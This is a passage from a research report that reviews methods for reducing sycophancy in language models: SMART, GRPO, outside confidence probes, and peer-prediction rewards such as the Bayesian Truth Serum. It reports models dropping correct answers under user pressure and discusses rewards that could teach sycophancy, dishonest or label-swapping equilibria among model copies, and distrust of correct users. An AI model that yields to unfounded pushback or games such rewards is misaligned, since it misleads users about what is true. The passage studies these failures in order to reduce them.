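- avoiding vague or agreeable language
- factual correctness, on mathematics and physics questions.

On Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, five small models adopted a suggested wrong answer 69% to 80% of the time before training. Training lowered that rate by about 16 or 17 percentage points, so the models still adopted the suggestion more than half the time. It lowered the rate at which they gave in to a follow-up "Are you sure?" by only 0 to 4 points.

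The second result is weak evidence on whether the training carries over to pushback, because the untrained models had given in only 0% to 6% of the time. The rate of giving in fell proportionally more than the adoption of suggested answers. For Mistral 7B, the former fell from 6.2% to 1.9% and the latter from 80% to 64%. But with 200 questions per test, the drop in giving in was only from about 12 cases to 4, too few to support a conclusion either way.

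The trained models' answers to opposing passages differed more than before, so the models had not simply become stubborn. The change suggests they paid more attention to the evidence. But Mohsin and colleagues did not test a user who is right and has no passage to cite. Their reward gives such a user no weight, because the ideal response under it is the same whether or not the user makes a claim. In the first section's terms, this treats users as equally likely to object to right and wrong answers. That is true of their scripted user, who asserts the same position whatever the passage supports, but probably not of real people.

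Two other features of this reward would work against calibration. It compares each response with the answer the model gave without pressure, even in the part called factual correctness, so a model can earn reward for keeping a wrong answer. The fourth part penalises hedged wording, so a model whose confidence should fall from 80% to 57% could lose reward for expressing the lower confidence.

### Rewarding the reasoning

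*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMART, a method that rewards both the final answer and the reasoning that leads to it. SMART searches through many possible lines of reasoning and then trains the model on them. A correct final answer earns 1 point, and each step earns a bonus for reducing uncertainty, measured by *entropy*. Entropy is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

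The bonus isn't a proper scoring rule, though it may look like one because it uses a probability distribution over answers. Suppose the model's reasoning takes it from 50% to 99% confidence in one of two answers. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08, so the formula gives a bonus of 0.92 whether or not the answer is right. Rewarding the improvement in the logarithmic score would instead give 0.99 bits if the answer is right and −5.6 if it is wrong. Entropy measures the expected logarithmic score under the model's own probabilities, so rewarding lower entropy always favours greater certainty. Only the point for a right answer counteracts this.

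SMART nevertheless did well on the answers themselves. Beigi and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters, which got 52% to 58% of questions right before any challenge. They also took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. The ranges cover the three models:

| Method | Accuracy after a challenge | Right corrections accepted |
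|---|---|---|
| No training, told to think step by step | 8–15% | 61–75% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with wrong claims | not tested | 27–47% |
| GRPO | 31–45% | 36–50% |
| SMART | 50–60% | 65–80% |

The GRPO row is a useful comparison because GRPO's reward depended only on outcomes. The users in these training conversations were always wrong, since the method starts from either a challenge to a right answer or a question containing a false claim. The previous section's arithmetic implies that such training teaches models to distrust users, and the GRPO models did accept fewer right corrections than untrained models told to think step by step. SMART mostly avoided this problem, perhaps because its search rewarded working out the question again, which helps whether the user is right or wrong.

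Some of the improvement depended on the wording of the challenge used in training, which was roughly "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" When the researchers changed it to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", the accuracy of Llama 2 trained with SMART fell from 52% to 39%. With GRPO, it fell from 37% to 17%.

The results before training also make the very low rates of giving in from the previous experiment harder to interpret. Here, a challenge cut Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, while Mohsin and colleagues found that it gave in 6% of the time on the same benchmark. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or scored the replies differently. Either way, the sizes of their improvements aren't directly comparable.

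### Fewer flips without better updating

All these experiments judged success by whether the model changed its answer. The results of Guo and colleagues showed that this depends partly on how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 versions of open models before and after post-training, and reports that post-training changes this firmness far more than it changes how much a claim sways the model.

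Training can make a model look less sycophantic by making it overconfident. Suppose a question has two options and an objection divides the odds of the model's answer by three. A model that was 70% sure falls to 44% and switches, while a model that was 90% sure falls to 75% and keeps its answer. Training that raises confidence from 70% to 90% without improving accuracy therefore prevents the switch, even though the objection still divides the odds by three.

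### Estimating confidence from outside the model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured calibration error separately at each turn of a conversation. They asked a question, replied with a message chosen at random from a set of persuasive ones, and continued until the model changed its answer. The table shows ECE at the first and second turns for Llama 3.1 8B on three question sets:

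| Confidence measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.07 → 0.22 | 0.24 → 0.35 |
| Reported confidence | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Probe trained on all turns together | 0.07 → 0.21 | 0.06 → 0.16 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| Probe trained turn by turn (MTCal) | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.06 |

Their best-known figures, increases in error of 10 to 20 points after persuasion, are based on the probability the model gave its words. The error in reported confidence also rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, it rose from 0.44 to 0.58, whereas *Not One Belief* found that it fell for the same model on trivia. The two studies used different user messages and may have asked for confidence differently, so even the direction of the effect may depend on these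 details.

The last row of the table shows Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MTCal, a probe (here, a small two-layer network) that outputs a confidence figure. To train it, they sorted the answers from each turn into bins by the probability of their words, found the accuracy of each bin, and penalised the squared gap between the probe's figure and that accuracy. On TriviaQA, the second-turn error was 2.3% with MTCal, compared with 26.4% when the probability of the words was used as the confidence figure.

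This penalty resembles the Brier score but isn't a proper score for individual answers. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 30% chance. The bin's accuracy is 60%, so the penalty is lowest when every answer gets 60%, even if the probe can distinguish the two groups. The Brier score would favor 90% and 30%, which have an average penalty of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for giving every answer 60%. Zhang and colleagues chose bin accuracy because they wanted to reduce ECE, and training on right-or-wrong labels tends to produce extreme figures with no guarantee of calibration. The Brier score improved much less than ECE did. Over all turns on TriviaQA, it was 0.200 for MTCal and 0.222 for the probability of the words.

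Disputed answers need to be assessed separately because pooling them with other answers can hide poor calibration. The probe in the third row had an ECE of 0.08 on TriviaQA with all turns pooled, but 0.21 on the answers given just after the first persuasive message.

MTCal also carried over well when trained on TriviaQA and tested on the other two sets. But it corrects a separate probe's estimate of confidence and leaves the language model unchanged. If Llama would have switched its answer from the Volga to the Danube, with an apology and a stated confidence of 90%, it will still do so. A developer could display the probe's estimate beside the reply, which might help users a lot, but they would then see two conflicting confidence figures.

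Zhang and colleagues' second method, ConfChat, uses the probe to influence the reply. At each step of writing, it takes the most likely next words, uses the probe to score confidence in each, and averages this score with the model's own probability. From the second turn on, it also adds the scores from the first turn, before the user objected. Accuracy rose by 1.3% on average at the first turn, and for Llama it stayed relatively stable as the persuasion continued.

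The tests of ConfChat did not measure how often it accepted correct objections. Carrying over scores from before the user spoke favours the original answer whatever the user says, so it would probably make ConfChat less likely to accept correct objections as well as wrong ones.

### Taking the user's behaviour into account

An outside estimate can also include information about the user. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, started from *Platt scaling*, a standard correction that takes a raw confidence signal Z and fits

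log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + β,

where P is the corrected probability of being right, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit past answers. Their version, SyRoUP, lets both numbers depend on what the user did, such as making no suggestion, making one, or making one with high or low confidence. A raw 80% can then mean one thing when the user has stayed silent and another when the model has just heard the user's opinion.

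They chose the numbers by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic penalty. So this method applies a strictly proper score to answers that a user may have influenced. But it trains only a few numbers outside the model, and the user's suggestion came with the question, before the model had answered.

To evaluate the estimates, they used the *Brier skill score*, the percentage by which the Brier score improves on always reporting the average accuracy. (The overconfident model in the first section's calibration example would score about 10%.) On question answering, with the correction refitted for each group of users, the results were:

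| Share of users' suggestions that are right | Ordinary Platt scaling | SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 13.1% |

The benefit is therefore largest when users are usually right. On a second task, predicting how conversations would end, some simulated users also said they were 20% or 80% sure. When those figures matched how often the users were right, SyRoUP had a skill score of 5.0%, while ordinary scaling scored slightly below zero. When users were right half the time regardless of how sure they said they were, their stated confidence contained no information, and SyRoUP's score was only 0.2%.

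Sicilia and colleagues also checked whether people could detect a user's influence by reading the model's reasoning. Only 1.5% of Qwen2 72B's explanations mentioned the user's suggestion. People did not find explanations written after a wrong suggestion significantly less convincing than those written without one. A confidence figure that accounts for the user could therefore give readers information they would struggle to get from the reply.

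### Training the stated probability

Of these projects, only BASIL trained the probability that a model states after hearing an opinion. In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues compare that probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. They ask each question with some evidence and no opinion, then with a third party's opinion, then with the user's. This separates the effect of hearing any opinion from the extra effect of the opinion being the user's.

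They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, in two ways. BayesSFT took the 600 examples in which the model's stated probability had been closest to the Bayesian figure, and trained the model to give the same probability in all three conditions. BayesDPO showed the model two candidate probabilities and preferred the one closer to the Bayesian figure. Both reduced the average gap from that figure. Converting their average shifts into the effect on a belief that starts at 50% gives:

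| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 76% |
| BayesSFT | 66% | 68% |
| BayesDPO | 57% | 67% |

BayesSFT nearly removed the extra influence that users had over the model compared with third parties, but mostly by making the model more responsive to third parties. The total effect depended on how the researchers obtained the probability. When they drew five answers per question, BayesSFT increased the shift towards the user from 62% to 68%, while BayesDPO reduced it to 59%.

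Atwell and colleagues argue that a user's opinion is evidence, but their training target was the same probability with and without the opinion. A perfectly trained model would therefore give opinions no weight. Neither method uses a proper scoring rule to score the model's probabilities against real outcomes, and there was no test of whether the model still accepted correct objections.

They also tried correcting the probabilities afterwards, without training. Suppose answers that the model gives at 80% are right only 70% of the time. The correction lowers the starting figure to 70%, which multiplies its odds by 0.58, and multiplies the odds after the evidence by the same factor. If the evidence justified a drop from 80% to 57% and the model made it, the correction would turn 57% into 44%, which is what Bayes' rule gives from a starting point of 70%. Correcting both figures made the models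 more consistent, while correcting only the starting figure made them less consistent. But this method preserves any overreaction. If the model had instead dropped to 30%, the correction would take it to 20%, further from the right figure of 44%.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have used a proper scoring rule to train a model's reported confidence on conversations containing pushback. Nor does anyone seem to have run the experiment most needed to answer this report's question, which is to test a model trained this way on single questions, such as the RLCR model, for how its confidence changes after a user objects.

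Researchers are still developing rewards for single answers. Like RLCR, *RL-ARC* (2026) subtracts a Brier penalty from a correctness reward, but it also uses the confidence expressed during reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards that depend on several questions at once, and reports that removing its Brier term had little effect or even helped. Neither reward has a term for a user's reply. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) addresses a user's stated view, but uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a reward that needs no answer key. Sahoo ran roughly the reverse experiment, rewarding agreement and then checking calibration, but on questions without pushback.

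The easier half of the missing experiment would need no new training method. Researchers could take an RLCR model and a copy trained only for correctness, ask both the same questions, have users object to the answers, and ask the models for their confidence again. Because the two models differ only in their reward, a difference in how well they handle objections would be evidence about the scoring rule's effect.

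The test would need at least two kinds of user, and the model would need to be told how often each kind objects to right and wrong answers. If the model starts out 80% confident in an answer, its confidence should fall to 57% after an objection from the users in the first section's example, and stay at 80% after an objection from a user who objects to everything. A model that has only learned to report middling confidence would give similar figures in both cases. About 300 disputed answers at a given confidence level would be enough to measure their accuracy to within 6 percentage points.

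The more expensive half would apply the RLCR reward at every turn of such conversations during training. The test should include kinds of users and wordings the model did not see in training, since SMART's accuracy fell by 13 points when the researchers rephrased a single sentence. It should also measure how often the model accepts valid corrections and how well calibrated it is on disputed answers.

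## How can honest answers be rewarded without an answer key?

Every reward described so far requires a person or program to check whether the answer was right. *Peer prediction* mechanisms are designed for questions where nobody can check, such as whether a restaurant is any good. They reward each respondent based on how their report compares with other respondents' reports.

The obvious scheme, paying two people whenever they give the same answer, can reward lying, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. To apply their numbers to restaurants, suppose half of all restaurants are good and half are mediocre, and diners enjoy 85% of meals at the good ones and 45% at the mediocre ones. A diner who has just had a bad meal should think less of the restaurant, but should still expect a 54% chance that the next diner will enjoy their meal. If the next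 diner reports honestly, saying "I enjoyed it" has a 54% chance of matching and telling the truth has only a 46% chance, so the first diner has a reason to lie and bad meals go unreported.

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) shows that rewarding agreement also rewards honesty when respondents always think the other person is most likely to give the same answer as theirs, for example when two people count the customers in the same room at the same time. People with unusual opinions or experiences don't meet this condition, and their reports are often the most valuable.

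### Turning a report into a forecast

In Miller and colleagues' method, the organiser uses your answer to forecast another respondent's, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose you and a peer answer the same yes-or-no question. If your honest answer is yes, the peer will say yes with probability 0.7, and if it is no, with probability 0.3. When you report "yes", the organiser enters a forecast of 70% on your behalf, and when you report "no", a forecast of 30%. Suppose your honest answer is yes. The average Brier penalty for each report is

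- honest "yes": 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- false "no": 0.7 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.37.

If you lie, the scheme enters a forecast that you think is 40 percentage points off, which adds 0.4², or 0.16, to your average penalty. The scheme also rewards effort. If you answer without looking at the question, you have no idea what the peer will say, and either report has an average penalty of 0.29. That is 0.08 more than if you look and answer honestly, and the organiser can scale up all the payments until the difference makes looking worthwhile.

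The disappointed diner now does better by being honest, because the average penalty for honesty is 0.25, compared with 0.28 for claiming to have enjoyed the meal. The answer "I didn't enjoy it" is entered as a forecast that the next diner has a 54% chance of enjoying the meal, so the diner can answer honestly while still expecting most people to disagree.

This guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary scoring rule, which uses an answer key and makes honesty your best strategy whatever anyone else does. Here, honest reporting by everyone is only a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. If your peer lies, honesty may no longer be your best strategy.

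The organiser also has to know the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Under the Brier score, a respondent expects the best score from whichever forecast is closer to their own belief. Suppose a respondent's honest answer is no, but they think there is a 55% chance that the peer will say yes. The 70% forecast is 15 points away from that belief and the 30% forecast is 25 points away, so the respondent expects a better score from answering "yes". Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings, which requires a long record of similar questions.

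### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 to get the missing information from the respondents. In the *Bayesian Truth Serum* (BTS), each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The payment adds two scores:

- an *information score*, ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ), where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave the same answer k, and ȳₖ is the average prediction of that share
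- a *prediction score*, Σ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ/x̄ₖ), summed over all possible answers, where yₖ is the respondent's own prediction for answer k.

The average prediction is a geometric mean, computed by averaging the logarithms of the predictions. The information score is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

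Suppose respondents are asked whether the Volga or the Danube is Europe's longest river. They all predict that 40% will say the Danube, but 60% do. Answering "the Danube" earns an information score of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and answering "the Volga" earns ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Everyone's prediction score is 0.6 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.6/0.4) = −0.08. The wrong answer, the Danube, therefore earns 0.32 in total and the right one, the Volga, earns −0.49, because the formula uses only the respondents' answers and predictions, not the rivers' actual lengths.

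The prediction score is a logarithmic scoring rule applied to the observed shares, so your best prediction is the one you believe. It is less obvious why the information score rewards an honest answer. In a very large group of honest diners, these are the average information scores in the restaurant example:

| | Says "I enjoyed it" | Says "I didn't enjoy it" |
|---|---|---|
| Diner who enjoyed the meal | 0.04 | −0.34 |
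| Diner who didn't | −0.19 | 0.15 |

Each diner's own experience is evidence about everyone else's. Disappointed diners expect 46% of the others to be disappointed, while satisfied diners expect only 29% to be. A disappointed diner therefore expects disappointment to be more common than diners predict on average, though still a minority view.

The same reasoning works for any number of possible answers. Some algebra shows that, apart from a term you can't influence, your score is the logarithmic score of the forecast your answer implies about the restaurant's quality, minus the logarithmic score of the forecast it implies about one other diner's answer. Lying makes both forecasts worse, but it harms the quality forecast at least as much because one diner's answer is only a noisy sign of quality. If the disappointed diner lies, the quality score falls by 0.41 and the subtracted score falls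 by 0.07, for a net loss of 0.34.

The argument assumes that the group is large enough for the observed share to reveal the restaurant's quality, that diners' experiences are independent once the quality is known, and that they all start with the same beliefs about restaurants. The organiser doesn't need to know those beliefs.

### Smaller groups

The number of respondents BTS needs to reward honesty depends on their beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) give an example with three respondents in which a dishonest answer scores higher than an honest one. One respondent favours "yes" and thinks there is a 76% chance that another respondent agrees. Answering "yes" would score −0.45 on average, while answering "no" would score 0.30.

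Each comparison uses only one other person's answer, and BTS adds a small correction to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the recorded share of "yes" can only be one third or two thirds. The other respondents predict shares as high as 76%, so "yes" usually looks less common than predicted.

Their *Robust BTS* uses the same two reports but makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more, and no payment is ever negative. It makes a forecast for you by moving a colleague's prediction up if you answer "yes" and down if you answer "no". The size of the move is the distance from the colleague's prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. If the colleague predicts 34% "yes", your forecast becomes 68% when you answer "yes" and 0% when you answer "no". The mechanism then scores this forecast against a third respondent's answer, using a version of the Brier score.

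Suppose you honestly favour "yes". If you knew the colleague's prediction and added your own evidence to it, your belief would be higher than 34%. Since 34% is halfway between zero and 68%, your belief would be closer to 68%. The Brier score favours the forecast closer to your belief, so "yes" is the better report. In the example where the original BTS failed, the honest answer now earns 0.79 on average and the false one 0.66.

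Robust BTS works only for questions with two possible answers. Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extend it to questions with more answers in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, but their version requires restrictions on the respondents' beliefs.

### Asking only for the answer

Predicting how a crowd will answer is extra work, and people are often bad at it. The Peer Truth Serum of Faltings and colleagues doesn't require this prediction. It rewards your answer only if it matches a peer's, and the reward is larger for answers that have been rare. If R is the published share of past respondents who gave your answer, a match earns 1/R.

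In the restaurant example, if the published shares are 65% satisfied and 35% disappointed, a match on "enjoyed it" earns 1/0.65 = 1.54 and a match on "didn't enjoy it" earns 1/0.35 = 2.86. A disappointed diner who tells the truth has only a 46% chance of a match, but because the payment is higher, they average 1.33, compared with 0.82 for lying. A satisfied diner averages 1.09 for the truth and 0.82 for lying. Someone who never ate there averages exactly 1 with either answer, so if the organiser subtracts 1 from every payment, people have no reason to answer without information.

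Honesty is an equilibrium under two conditions. First, having an experience must raise your estimate of how common it is by a larger proportion than it raises your estimate for any other answer. Second, the published shares must be close to what respondents believed beforehand. With these numbers, honesty is an equilibrium as long as the published share of satisfied diners is between 54% and 71%. If it were 90%, even satisfied diners would do better to say they were disappointed.

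Faltings and colleagues call such lies "helpful" because they move the published share back towards the truth, after which honesty is the best strategy again. This is fine for an organiser who wants only an accurate overall distribution, but much less useful to someone who needs each answer to be informative, because during the correction everyone may give the same answer regardless of their experience.

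### Using several questions

Asking respondents for predictions avoids the need to know the probabilities in advance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the main alternative, giving each respondent several similar questions.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a mechanism that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013. Two people review some of the same restaurants. They earn 1 point if they agree about a restaurant that both reviewed, and lose 1 point if one person's verdict on a second restaurant matches the other's verdict on a third. They don't know in advance which restaurants will be used for the reward and which for the deduction. The deduction offsets the agreement expected by chance.

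If both diners are honest, they agree about the same restaurant 62.5% of the time and about two different restaurants 54.5% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.08 points, on average. If they both always say "I enjoyed it", they lose a point for every point they gain and earn nothing. When a question has two possible answers, and one person's answer makes the same answer from another person more likely, no strategy earns more on average than honesty.

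Having more possible answers causes a problem when some are similar. If one teacher gives an essay 1 out of 5, a colleague is more likely to give it 1 or 2. The two could then earn more by agreeing to call every 2 a 1. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other. The condition that makes it safe to reward simple agreement held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

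Their *Correlated Agreement* mechanism therefore also counts two different answers as agreeing if they tend to occur together. The organiser needs to know which pairs of answers tend to do so, but not how strongly, and can estimate which ones do from the reports if there are enough questions. No strategy then earns a higher reward than honesty, and ignoring the question always earns a lower one.

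| Mechanism | Each respondent gives | The organiser must know | Honesty is an equilibrium for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | An answer | How likely each answer makes every other | Two or more respondents |
| BTS | An answer and a prediction | Nothing about respondents' beliefs | Large groups |
| Robust BTS | An answer and a prediction | Nothing about respondents' beliefs | Three or more respondents, two possible answers |
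| Peer Truth Serum | An answer | Roughly what respondents believed beforehand | Two or more respondents |
| Correlated Agreement | Answers to several similar questions | Which answers tend to occur together | Two or more respondents, three or more questions |

Lehmann (2024), reviewing the many mechanisms proposed since BTS, suggests that the simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

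### Equilibria in which nobody is honest

An equilibrium is only a stable arrangement, and a mechanism can have several. In the yes-or-no example from Miller and colleagues' scheme, suppose everyone says "yes" without reading the question. Each respondent is assigned a 70% forecast that their peer will say "yes". The peer always does, so the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. Nobody gains by switching to "no", which would raise their penalty to 0.49. Honest respondents have an average penalty of 0.21, so the group does better by giving uninformative answers.

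*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) points out that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of this scheme. It describes an experiment in which online workers told the truth less often when paid by peer prediction than when paid a flat fee. The workers had not been told that honesty was an equilibrium, which may have affected the result. Shnayder and colleagues cite another study in which uninformative answers were not a problem, but its questions had many possible answers, which makes coordination harder. Kong and colleagues show that, for questions with two answers, a careful choice of scoring rule and a small change to the mechanism can make honesty pay best, though the organiser still has to know the probabilities.

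BTS does somewhat better. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the information score is ln(1/1) = 0, while honest diners in the restaurant example average 0.08. Prelec proved that no equilibrium has a higher average information score than honesty, though others can tie with it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* notes that when the two scores have equal weight, the payments to all respondents add up to zero whatever they report. A group that colludes under those weights therefore loses nothing in total.

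Another kind of dishonest equilibrium is harder to remove. If everyone swaps the labels, saying "yes" for no and "no" for yes, and adjusts their predictions to match, BTS and the multi-question mechanisms reward them exactly as much as honest respondents. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that any mechanism with no information about the respondents' beliefs will, in some situations, reward a relabelled equilibrium at least as much as honesty. An organiser who sees only the reports can't distinguish a population that has swapped its labels from an honest one with the opposite opinions.

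Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination. Their argument seems right for human strangers but is less reassuring for copies of one language model, which share the same weights and will tend to adopt a new habit together. Still, if the model starts out mostly honest, training won't push it towards swapped labels, because the first few responses to swap would lose reward.

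### Shared beliefs and shared mistakes

The proofs for most of these mechanisms assume a *common prior*, meaning that respondents hold the same beliefs before they see their own evidence. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call this unrealistic assumption the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. In their mechanism, a separate "expert" predicts one respondent's answer with and without seeing another's, and the second respondent is rewarded according to how much their answer improves the prediction. Qiu et al. prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, provided there are many respondents and experts and their beliefs are drawn from the same population. Intuitively, a lie designed around one person's beliefs won't suit a large and varied group.

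A large group doesn't help if all its members can see the same irrelevant information. Suppose a user states a random opinion about each restaurant, positive half the time, and both reviewers see it. If they repeat it, they always agree about the same restaurant and agree about different ones half the time. The multi-question mechanism then gives them an average reward of 0.5, about six times the 0.08 that honest reviewers get. The reward would therefore favor sycophancy, which it was intended to discourage.

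This is consistent with the result that no strategy scores higher than honesty, because that result covers only strategies based on each respondent's own evidence. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and cite a proposal to fix it by checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. That requires an answer key for some of the questions.

Miller and colleagues discuss a related case, a "yes man" who has his own opinion of a business plan and some idea of what his boss thinks. If his report is scored against the boss's, no scoring rule can get him to reveal only his own opinion. They recommend asking about things where such extra knowledge does not help predict the next report. For a language model, that would mean scoring its answer against responses from copies that had not seen the user's opinion.

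Respondents can also make the same mistake independently. If most people mistakenly believe that Europe's longest river is the Danube rather than the Volga, an honest respondent who shares that belief will answer "the Danube." These mechanisms are designed to reward respondents for reporting what they believe, even when it is false. Adding more respondents with the same misconception doesn't correct the error.

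### Why an answer and a prediction are not a confidence

A respondent who is 99% sure the answer is the Volga and one who is 57% sure both submit "the Volga" to BTS. Each also predicts how other people will answer, but that prediction can be far from the respondent's own confidence. A geographer might be 99% sure of the Volga and still expect only 40% of respondents to choose it.

If the organiser also asks for confidence as a probability and scores it against a peer's answer with the Brier score, the respondent does best by reporting the probability that the peer agrees, which for the geographer is 40%. The earlier correction for unreliable graders could in principle recover the 99% if the organiser knew the peers' error rates, but it would fail if peers tended to make the same mistakes as the respondent.

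A model that is 80% sure the answer is the Volga before a user objects would submit "the Volga" to BTS both before and after the objection. Its information score would be the same whether its confidence fell to the justified 57%, fell to 51% or stayed at 80%.

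## Do peer-prediction rewards make language models resist pressure?

Prelec designed the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) for surveys of people. Using it in training requires many respondents for every question, which GRPO already provides by sampling many responses to the same prompt. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy treat each sampled response as a respondent and use its BTS score as its reward. This training doesn't need an answer key or human ratings.

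### Sixty-four samples as a crowd

The dataset has 1,000 true/false questions, each paired with a user's opinion. In one, the user says, "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital," and then asks whether the capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw (it is). SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, answered each training question 64 times. Every response contained some reasoning, an answer, and a guess at the percentage of people on Earth who would say "true". Although the guess is about people, Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) compares it with all 64 of the model's answers to that question. The prompt asked about people because a model has no familiar population of peers to make guesses about.

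The theory of Mytsyk and colleagues assumes that, for each sample, the model first reaches a conclusion that the user does not affect. It then either reports that conclusion or, with some fixed probability, repeats the user's view instead, which makes the sample sycophantic. In support, they point to responses whose reasoning argues for one answer and whose last line gives the opposite.

From this they prove three theorems:

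- Whatever answer a sample gives, its best prediction is the share it honestly expects in the group.
- In a very large group, repeating the user earns less on average than reporting one's own conclusion. This holds when all the other samples are honest, and also when some of them are sycophantic.
- In a very large group, the samples can't raise their average information score by all adopting the same answering rule.

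An example shows how an honest minority can come out ahead. Suppose the question is whether the Volga is Europe's longest river, and the user insists that it's the Danube. Without the user, 80% of the samples would say yes. Half of them now repeat the user's view, so only 40% say yes. If all the samples make the same prediction, the information scores are:

| Predicted share of "yes" | "Yes" earns | "No" earns |
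|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.29 | −0.15 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.56 | +0.69 |

If the samples predict that 30% of the group will answer "yes", they expect more of the group to give in than actually does, so "yes" is surprisingly common and earns more. If they predict 70%, they have overlooked the user's influence, and giving in earns more. If the prediction is exactly right, both answers earn the same, and the model learns nothing about which to give. The reward therefore works only if the predictions allow for pressure in general without anticipating the exact split of answers on each question.

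The prediction score is supposed to correct predictions like the 70%. Until it does, training could make the model more sycophantic. In four of the five runs that used some part of BTS, sycophancy rose for a while before it fell. It did not rise in a run that rewarded correct answers.

The theorems compare average rewards, and Mytsyk and colleagues say they have not proved that training lowers sycophancy. Honest samples get higher rewards than sycophantic ones only on average over many questions. On a particular question, a sample that repeats the user's view can get the higher reward, especially when the model already mostly agrees with the user. A group that reports the opposite of what it believes also gets the same reward as an honest group, as with the swapped labels in the previous section.

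### What BTS training changed

The main measure is the share of 100 test questions on which the model changed its answer when the user's opinion was added. BTS training reduced this share from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by 2 points. The table compares these changes, in percentage points, with those from other rewards and from three methods that use an answer key, including SMART from the section on training against pushback.

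| Training | Needs an answer key | Answers that flip | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | No | −19 | +13 |
| Information score alone | No | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score alone | No | −14 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | No | −15 | +14 |
| Robust BTS | No | +11 | −13 |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | No | 0 | −5 |
| Correctness-only reward | Yes | −18 | +17 |
| Fine-tuning on invented user opinions | Yes | −23 | +22 |
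| Fine-tuning only the parts that drive sycophancy | Yes | −21 | +19 |
| SMART | Yes | −6 | 0 |

BTS did about as well as the correctness-only reward, which is impressive because BTS doesn't use correct answers in training. But with 100 test questions and one training run per row, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better. BTS also used roughly eighty times as much computation as either kind of fine-tuning, because it generates 64 responses for each training question. It makes sense only when correct answers are scarce and computing power is plentiful.

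The effect did not carry over well to other models. On the same true/false test, BTS training hardly changed Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma 3 4B, whose flip rates rose by 1 to 3 points. Qwen3 started at 10%, so it had less room to improve. Phi-3-mini improved by 9 points, but only after Mytsyk and colleagues picked an earlier version of the model by hand, using the correct answers. The version their automatic rule selected gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion because its answers no longer depended on the question.

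After training on five-turn conversations with users who said things like "I still disagree. Are you sure about your answer?", all five models held their position for longer in conversations of this kind, and the change was statistically significant for three of them. These conversations are closer to real pushback than an opinion placed before the question. However, the users never had a good reason for the model to change its mind, and in two of the three kinds of conversation, a model that never changed its answer could get a perfect score.

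The users in the true/false test may have been just as unhelpful, since all six opinions printed in the paper are wrong. With such users, a correctness reward can teach a model to distrust everyone who disagrees with it. BTS has a real advantage here because it uses no answer key from which a model could learn this distrust. But nobody tested whether the trained model still accepted correct suggestions, or whether its stated confidence was better calibrated.

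### Why did it work?

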